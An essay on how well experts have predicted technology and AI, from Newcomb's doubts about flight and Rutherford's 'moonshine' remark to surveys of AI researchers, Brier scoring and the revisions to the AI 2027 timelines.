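The astronomer Simon Newcomb gave reasons for his doubts about flying machines in magazine articles in 1901 and October 1903. He thought that a machine able to carry even one man would require "some new metal or some new force". His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load. He expected the first successful flyer to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He also asked how a machine that needed speed to stay up could ever land.

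Newcomb's scaling is correct, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Lift increases with the square of speed, so the larger machine can carry the doubled load by flying 41% faster. Flying faster takes more engine power per kilogram, but petrol engines were improving quickly. An aeroplane can also touch down while moving and slow down on the ground. Eight weeks after Newcomb's second article, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew using a 12-horsepower engine built in their own workshop, without any new metal or force.

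Wilbur Wright had been pessimistic too. In a 1908 speech in France, he recalled telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. Their glider that summer produced far less lift than they had calculated, partly because they used a standard figure for air pressure that was about 50% too high. If he meant the forecast seriously, he had mistaken bad data for a sign that flight was far off. The brothers then tested about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel, got better figures, and flew in 1903.

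We have only Wright's own later account of this. *Failures in technology forecasting* (Aird, 2020) suggests that he may have invented or embellished the story, or just been venting his frustration. Even if he meant it, it was a private remark to his brother, so it is weak evidence about forecasts that experts make in public.

### Atomic energy

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". His reasoning was sound for the method physicists then used, which was to split atoms by firing particles at them, because nearly all the particles missed. If firing each particle takes one unit of energy, one particle in a million hits, and a hit releases 20 units, then a million units of energy produce 20.

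The mistake was to assume that people would always have to supply every particle. In London, the physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, which irritated him into looking for a way round the problem. He realised that if a split atom released two neutrons, and each split another atom, the reaction would sustain itself. After 80 doublings, one split atom becomes about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

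Szilard didn't know of any element that would do this. Other scientists didn't discover that uranium could be split until December 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago four years later. Rutherford was right about the methods known in 1933, but he was wrong to speak as if there could be no others.

### Quotations that nobody can trace

Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, supposedly said that "everything that can be invented has been invented". Nobody has found the sentence in his writing, but the British humour magazine *Punch* printed it as a joke at about that time. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, did write in the 1840s that progress seemed to announce a time "when human improvement must end", but he was probably marvelling at the pace of invention, not predicting that it would stop. There is also no good evidence that Thomas Watson of IBM made the famous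 estimate that there was a world market for five computers.

Aird checked the first and last entries in an online list of eminent people who had called flight impossible. He could substantiate the first, but for the last he found mostly inspirational web pages that repeated the quotation without a source. Two entries are too few to estimate how much of the list is false, but they show why a long list of quotations is weaker evidence than it looks.

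### Failures of nerve and imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted mistaken denials into two kinds in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons well from the known facts, but the vital facts are still undiscovered.

Newcomb's mistake was a failure of nerve, since he could have learned about engines and gliders from published work. Clarke's best example is A. W. Bickerton, a professor who argued in 1926 that no rocket could reach the Moon, because a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth and a gram of nitroglycerine releases only about 1,500. Both figures are about right, but the explosive doesn't have to escape the Earth. A rocket burns most of its fuel near the ground and sends up only a small part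 of its starting weight.

Rutherford's prediction was a failure of imagination, because the vital fact about uranium wasn't discovered until five years later. This kind of failure is harder to guard against than an error like Bickerton's, because we can check a calculation but can't list the discoveries that haven't happened. Clarke's distinction is also easier to apply in hindsight. A critic in 1933 who accused Rutherford of lacking imagination couldn't have named the missing discovery, and could have made the same accusation against someone who dismissed perpetual motion.

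### Promises that came to nothing, or came late

In 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that within two decades people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. Fission was an encouraging precedent, since it had gone from discovery to a working reactor in four years. But fusion fuel in a reactor has to be hotter than 100 million degrees, and the hot gas kept escaping from the magnetic fields meant to hold it. In 2022, an American laboratory finally got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, although the lasers had used roughly a hundred times as much electricity as the reaction released.

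Clarke himself made errors of this kind. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* quotes Clarke's 1960 suggestion that fusion-powered factories might be extracting metals from the sea before the end of the century. In 1949, Clarke expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Isaac Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

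Flying cars failed for a different reason. The American engineer Moulton Taylor built one that worked, and aviation authorities certified it in 1956, but the world's total came to about half a dozen. Taylor's vehicle was a compromise as both a car and an aeroplane, and its driver needed a pilot's licence. People who predicted flying cars in every garage were right that engineers could build them, but overestimated how many households would buy one.

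### Does the record count against today's sceptics?

The popular argument runs like this:

1. Eminent experts said that certain technologies were impossible or very distant.
2. Those technologies soon arrived.
3. Eminent experts now say the same about some other technology.
4. Therefore, they are probably wrong.

The first two steps show that experts can be badly wrong. The conclusion needs more, namely that they are wrong most of the time, and a list of failures can't show that. Suppose a writer collects twenty famous cases in which an expert said "never" and was wrong. Here are two invented histories that would both supply them:

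| | Experts are usually right | Experts are often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" claims | 1,000 | 40 |
| Claims that failed | 20 | 20 |
| Claims that held, mostly forgotten | 980 | 20 |
| Error rate | 2% | 50% |

The writer's list of failed predictions would be the same whether 50% or 2% of all such predictions were wrong, so we can't infer the error rate from it. We could distinguish the two rates with a random sample. If we drew four predictions at random, the chance that all four were wrong would be one in 16 at an error rate of 50%, but about one in 6 million at 2%.

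Aird makes this point against the philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both used the stories of Rutherford, Wright and the physicist Enrico Fermi. People who look for blunders will find a few whether experts are right 99% or 1% of the time. He also notes that several writers use the same handful of cases. This may be weak evidence that clear cases are hard to find, though the writers may just have read each other's work.

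His other objections concern the cases themselves. Rutherford's prediction was partly self-defeating, since it provoked Szilard into proving it wrong. Fermi told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. He was running one within four years, but events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so his estimate may have been reasonable.

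Readers of Aird's post disputed both points. One replied that Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery, which makes technology look less predictable. Another argued that an expert who says "remote" and means 10% misleads the public as badly as one who is wrong, and pointed out that four years before the first reactor, Fermi still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible. These are good points about how far to trust experts' confident statements, but they don't save the argument because they don't show how often experts are wrong.

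Ord's conclusion is more modest than the popular one, and Aird agrees with it. Ord says that an eminent scientist's denial should make us sceptical of a technology, but that we shouldn't bet our lives on the denial being right. Even a 2% error rate supports this caution if the stakes are high enough. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was there when Fermi gave his figure, said that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it.

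### Scoring whole collections

Estimating an error rate requires scoring every prediction in a collection, including the dull ones. The best-known collection is a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely by 2000 in a 1967 book. Albright (2002) reported in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* that fewer than half were good and timely. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard. Business use of computers was among the best rated, and human hibernation among the worst.

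A hit rate of 45% is bad only if the forecasters expected more. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 (17% to 83%), so they must have thought the main 100 were more than 83% likely. Muehlhauser reasonably concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

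Karnofsky commissioned a similar exercise on three writers known for their fiction rather than their forecasts. Researchers at the firm Arb went through about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, except those the scorers found ambiguous. Predictions counted as "difficult" if they went beyond the trends of their time or were unusually detailed.

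| | Right | Wrong | Share right | Share right, difficult only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

A success rate near 50% is better than chance, because most specific predictions are far less than 50% likely to come true by luck. For example, Asimov expected people in 2014 to read documents and books on the screens of their phones. Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He had a reason to hope that futurists would do well, because he has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. But he chose the writers without first studying their records, and Arb published its data and offered to pay for corrections. A bigger weakness is that most of the predictions had no clear date, so the scorers had to fill one in.

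Accuracy scores also depend on who does the scoring. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed his own 1999 predictions about 2009 and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct. According to Karnofsky, an outside assessment found about as many false as true. For Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

### Why the hit rates differ so much

Published accuracy rates for technology forecasts run from 14% to 76%, largely because researchers count different things. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years were correct, but only 14% of longer ones were. Forecasters were as likely to predict events too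 late as too early, so these errors don't show a general tendency to hype technology.

The 76% comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 to 1 but could skip any outside their fields, so each forecast had between four and ten assessors. A forecast scored 1 if anyone in the world had a tested system, a product on sale or even an experimental version in use. If a forecaster in 1990 expected a technology by 2010 and it appeared in 2001, Kott and Perconti would have counted the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure because their window opened only in 2004.

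Kott and Perconti's method was generous in other ways too. They dropped statements too vague to assess, and they judged whether a technology existed, not whether anyone had adopted it, so a prediction of flying cars would count as correct. But they also turned hedged forecasts into definite ones, which could make a careful writer look wrong.

The field also matters. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87 in their study, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright's panel had found the same pattern, with about 80% accuracy for computers and communication and less than 50% elsewhere. He suggests that computing was easier to predict because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. Those falling costs would help someone predict cheap computers, but would be much less help in predicting what people would do with them.

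Hit rates also leave out what forecasters failed to mention. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked at 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005. Of the 33 for which he could find market data, only four had annual sales above $10 billion by about 2015, and 14 were below $100 million. The magazine had missed smartphones, cloud computing and six other technologies that passed $10 billion. Sales are a rough measure of importance, and ten years may be too short a period to judge by. For example, natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, was on the list but then had sales below $5 billion.

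Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* is more pessimistic about what can be learned from such studies. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, and their forecasts usually can't be compared with a simple method, such as extending a trend line. Open Philanthropy had commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) to check at least 400 more forecasts, but it advises against drawing major conclusions from the results, partly because the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen.

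These studies mostly scored people who said that something would happen, but we can learn a little about doubters from the results. If 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations arrived in time, someone who had said "not by 2000" about all of them would have been right 55 times, though wrong about business computers. But "not by 2000" is a much safer claim than "never". None of the studies scored a collection of "never" claims, so the error rate that the argument from Kelvin and Rutherford depends on is unknown.

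## How good have predictions about AI been?

Many predictions about AI name a task and a date, so we can check them. Some of the earliest came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field. On 14 November 1957, Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that there were already machines that think, learn and create. He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

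### Simon and Newell's list

The two men published the speech as Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The predictions are quoted here in shortened form from Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020):

| Prediction for 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997, about 30 years late |
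| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 at the earliest, 2026 on a stricter reading |
| A computer will write music that critics think has considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | It hasn't |

The chess date is the year Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The date for the theorem depends on what counts as "important". In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but few mathematicians would have called it important. Some of the proofs of 2026 clearly qualify, but they came almost 60 years late.

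Simon didn't specify in his prediction about music which critics had to approve, or how many. In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, an imitation by a human composer, and an imitation by David Cope's program. They voted the program's piece the real Bach. Those listeners weren't critics, and the program was imitating Bach's style. But on the loosest reading, the prediction was true before Simon made it. He mentioned in the speech that a computer in Illinois was already composing, and that a "competent judge" had told him the results were interesting.

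The prediction about psychology was loosely worded too. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote the full version, which also allows "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". Psychologists did start to describe the mind as a processor of information, but most theories in areas such as personality and child development still have nothing to do with programs.

Simon and Newell knew that they were extrapolating from a few programs. They distinguished well-structured problems, which have clear goals and known methods, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. They admitted that most of an executive's decisions were ill-structured, but thought that research was already showing how computers could handle them. Their own program found proofs in logic, and others played draughts and a little chess. Logic, draughts and chess all have exact rules, so success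 with them was weak evidence that computers could handle ill-structured problems.

In 1965, Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in 1985 they weren't close to that.

### Dreyfus and Hofstadter

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that skilled people see what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and years of experience, not because they follow rules, and that nobody can write all of that down as a list of facts. He expected programs built from such lists to stall.

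Researchers spent decades writing down common sense for computers, and the resulting programs still failed outside narrow areas. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dreyfus's criticism among its five case studies, along with the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. Dreyfus had a much better idea of how hard the work would be than the conference's organisers, who had hoped that a small group could make a significant advance in one summer.

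Hubert Dreyfus did worse on chess. In 1965, he wrote that no program could play even at amateur level, and two years later he lost to one at MIT. He replied, fairly, that he had only been describing the programs of 1965. But he also thought that counting through moves could never replace the way strong players see the whole position, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion mostly by counting through moves.

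His wider conclusion about computers has not held up. Language models cope with ambiguous everyday language on ordinary digital computers, without a body, which he had doubted was possible. But they learned to do this from examples, after hand-written rules had failed, so his diagnosis of what was wrong with the methods of his day has held up.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, so it would not be only a chess player. He thought it might say that it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Deep Blue refuted this in 1997. Hofstadter was more careful about music, and expected computers to write beautiful pieces, but not soon.

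### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Networks did become good at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan. But in 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

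Hinton's forecast covered only reading scans, but he gave advice about the whole job. A radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, compares it with the medical history, talks to other doctors and takes legal responsibility for the report. A hospital that had followed his advice would have run short of radiologists even if he had been right about the scans.

### What happens when someone collects the predictions

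These cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for their fame. *How we're predicting AI–or failing to* (Armstrong and Sotala 2015, first published in 2012) used a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala expected these to be poor on theoretical grounds, because people develop good judgement when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, and nobody has yet been able to learn from seeing human-level AI arrive.

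The paper reports that expert predictions contradicted one another considerably and looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to attract interest, though the forecaster will probably have retired by then. The data did not support a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death.

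Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to how they had built and read their spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The public dataset doesn't label people as experts or non-experts. People still cite the paper to show that AI researchers know no more about the future of AI than anyone else, but it doesn't support that claim.

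Another weakness of the dataset is that it counts a survey as one prediction. In the early 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, about ten times as many people as had made the known public predictions from before 1980. Those public predictions were too early, but most of the people Michie surveyed correctly thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Researchers who expect a breakthrough soon are probably more likely to say so publicly, so a collection of public statements can make a whole field look more optimistic than it was.

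### What overconfidence costs

Simon, Dreyfus and Hinton gave no probabilities, so we can only call them right or wrong. When a forecaster does give one, we can use the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who gave it a 5% chance scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, while someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.0025 and 0.09 respectively.

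The bold forecaster therefore gains a little when right and loses a lot when wrong. Whether boldness pays depends on how often such events really happen:

| Stated probability | Average score if 5% of events happen | Average score if 30% happen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.2725 |
| 30% | 0.1100 | 0.2100 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

In the last column, someone who always says 5% does worse than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. The average penalty for a wrong probability is the square of its distance from the right one, which is 30% here. The penalty is therefore 0.25² = 0.0625 for saying 5% and 0.09 for saying "never", or 0%.

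Enthusiasts also make forecasts that score badly. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, includes Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36, where lower is better. A 5% forecast would have scored 0.0025. About eight months after his deadline, OpenAI announced that a newer model had solved one. That doesn't improve his score, and it shouldn't, because he had named a date. But it would also have been wrong to conclude from his failure that the idea was absurd. It takes dozens of scores to tell a forecaster's skill from luck.

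### The surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times, and asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks some of them when machines will be able to do every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance:

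| Survey | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 19 years earlier, so they weren't just repeating the old habit of placing AI a fixed number of years away. If they had kept saying 45 years, the date would have moved later, from 2061 to 2069. The largest shift came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

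The last column is hard to reconcile with the others. An occupation is made up of tasks, and both questions ask what machines could do, not what employers will adopt. If machines can do every task in 2042, they shouldn't need another 56 years to do every occupation. The survey's designers don't know why the gap is so large, though they suspect that the definitions and the framing of the questions contribute to it. Perhaps people think of exam-like problems when they read "task" and of a nurse or an electrician when they read "occupation". Quoting 2042 without 2098 leaves out half of the result.

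The sample also raises doubts. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 answers and analysed 1,580 of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. But the latest survey probably includes too few staff from the leading companies, who publish less than they used to at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents. These two biases could well skew the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

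### A song, a theorem and a bestseller

The surveys also ask about particular achievements, including creative ones. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and a *New York Times* bestseller by 2049. They thought a top-40 pop song would take about a decade, and publishable new mathematics more than forty years.

ChatGPT was writing passable school essays in 2022, four years earlier than predicted. AI reached the predicted milestone in mathematics about thirty years early, since human mathematicians were building on results from AI models by the summer of 2026.

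AI songwriting is close to the schedule researchers predicted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would create a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. In November 2025, a song by Breaking Rust, an AI-generated act, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads. Few people buy downloads now, so this is a much smaller success than a top-40 hit, and the chart doesn't test whether listeners can tell the song from a famous singer's work.

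A claim that AI has written a bestseller will be hard to judge, because sales depend on the name on the cover and the publisher's marketing, and a novelist who used a model for most of the writing may not admit it. A prize for quality seems a better test. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, finds new cures for cancer, and outcompetes every human software engineer. If the scenario requires all three, the chance of the novels alone must be at least 23%. One reader argues that the summary misreports the experts' answers, so the figure may be unreliable.

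### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked sooner than forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared older forecasts with actual scores on MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI experts underestimated progress on all three, as did superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general.

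Before 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to predict that year's progress in AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming bugs, to reach 88%, but it reached 81%. Part of that miss was due to the benchmark itself, because about one in six of its problems had seriously flawed tests.

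People who underestimate AI's test scores may still be right about when AGI will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to beat nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. Their record of underestimating benchmark scores is only a weak reason to suspect that these dates are too late, because AI's success on exams has not meant that it can do jobs.

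### AI 2027 and its authors' marks

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent forecast, is a month-by-month story of how AI might automate programming, then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year, but many readers missed that their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were somewhat later.

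AI Futures Project has, unusually, graded its own forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared each number in the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened, and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development predicted to take two years would take just over three. The scenario had the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

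In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Its least accurate prediction was that public attention would rise, which a survey showed hadn't happened. In the story, the Chinese government also gathers the country's AI projects into one by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that.

The authors' dates have moved in both directions:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year |
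| January 2026 | Autonomous programming in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated programming is mid-2028, not late 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 |

Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported the January dates, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported the change in April. Gary Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* had celebrated the delay in November 2025 and said that AGI would not come during Donald Trump's term. He may be right, since the term runs until January 2029, but within a year the forecasters he was criticizing had returned to 2027.

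*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) draws on a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't be surprising. It guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. From this, the update infers that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed below 4%. If METR is right, that forecast underestimated the speed-up and scores worse than 0.92, close to the maximum penalty.

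Others read the evidence differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that models complete much shorter pieces of real research than benchmarks or the AI 2027 scenario would suggest. He finds that the gap is growing. He had little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so he and METR could both be right. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi thinks it is somewhat less likely than not that an AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027.

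Good forecasters revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but these forecasts depend heavily on one or two uncertain measurements. Their dates moved from 2027 to the 2030s and back within twenty months, so no single date is reliable enough to plan around.

### Which way the errors went

In the 1950s, predictions of when a machine would pass a particular test were decades too early. Since about 2016, experts have more often predicted dates that were too late, for school essays, exam questions and theorems. The difference may be that Simon and Newell based their predictions on a few hand-built programs, whereas later researchers had methods that kept improving with more data and computing power, and many doubted the trend would continue.

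Predictions that machines would replace whole jobs have mostly been too early. In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five. A test covers only the part of a job that someone can write down and grade, so passing it doesn't show that a machine can do the whole job.

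Predicted dates for AGI are hard to judge because, until AGI arrives, only those that were too early can be shown to be wrong. The record will therefore look like a list of exaggerations until then. People may also disagree about when AGI has arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October survey of 103 researchers in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists.

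Hofstadter made a testable claim about what machines would never do, and it proved wrong. Dreyfus's claim about hand-written rules has held up because it was about a method, and he could explain why the method would fail. In the October survey, 3.9% of the researchers, about four people, said that AGI can't be built, while 52.4% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough. The second view resembles Dreyfus's argument about rules, and it can be tested, since a system that reached AGI using only today's methods would disprove it.
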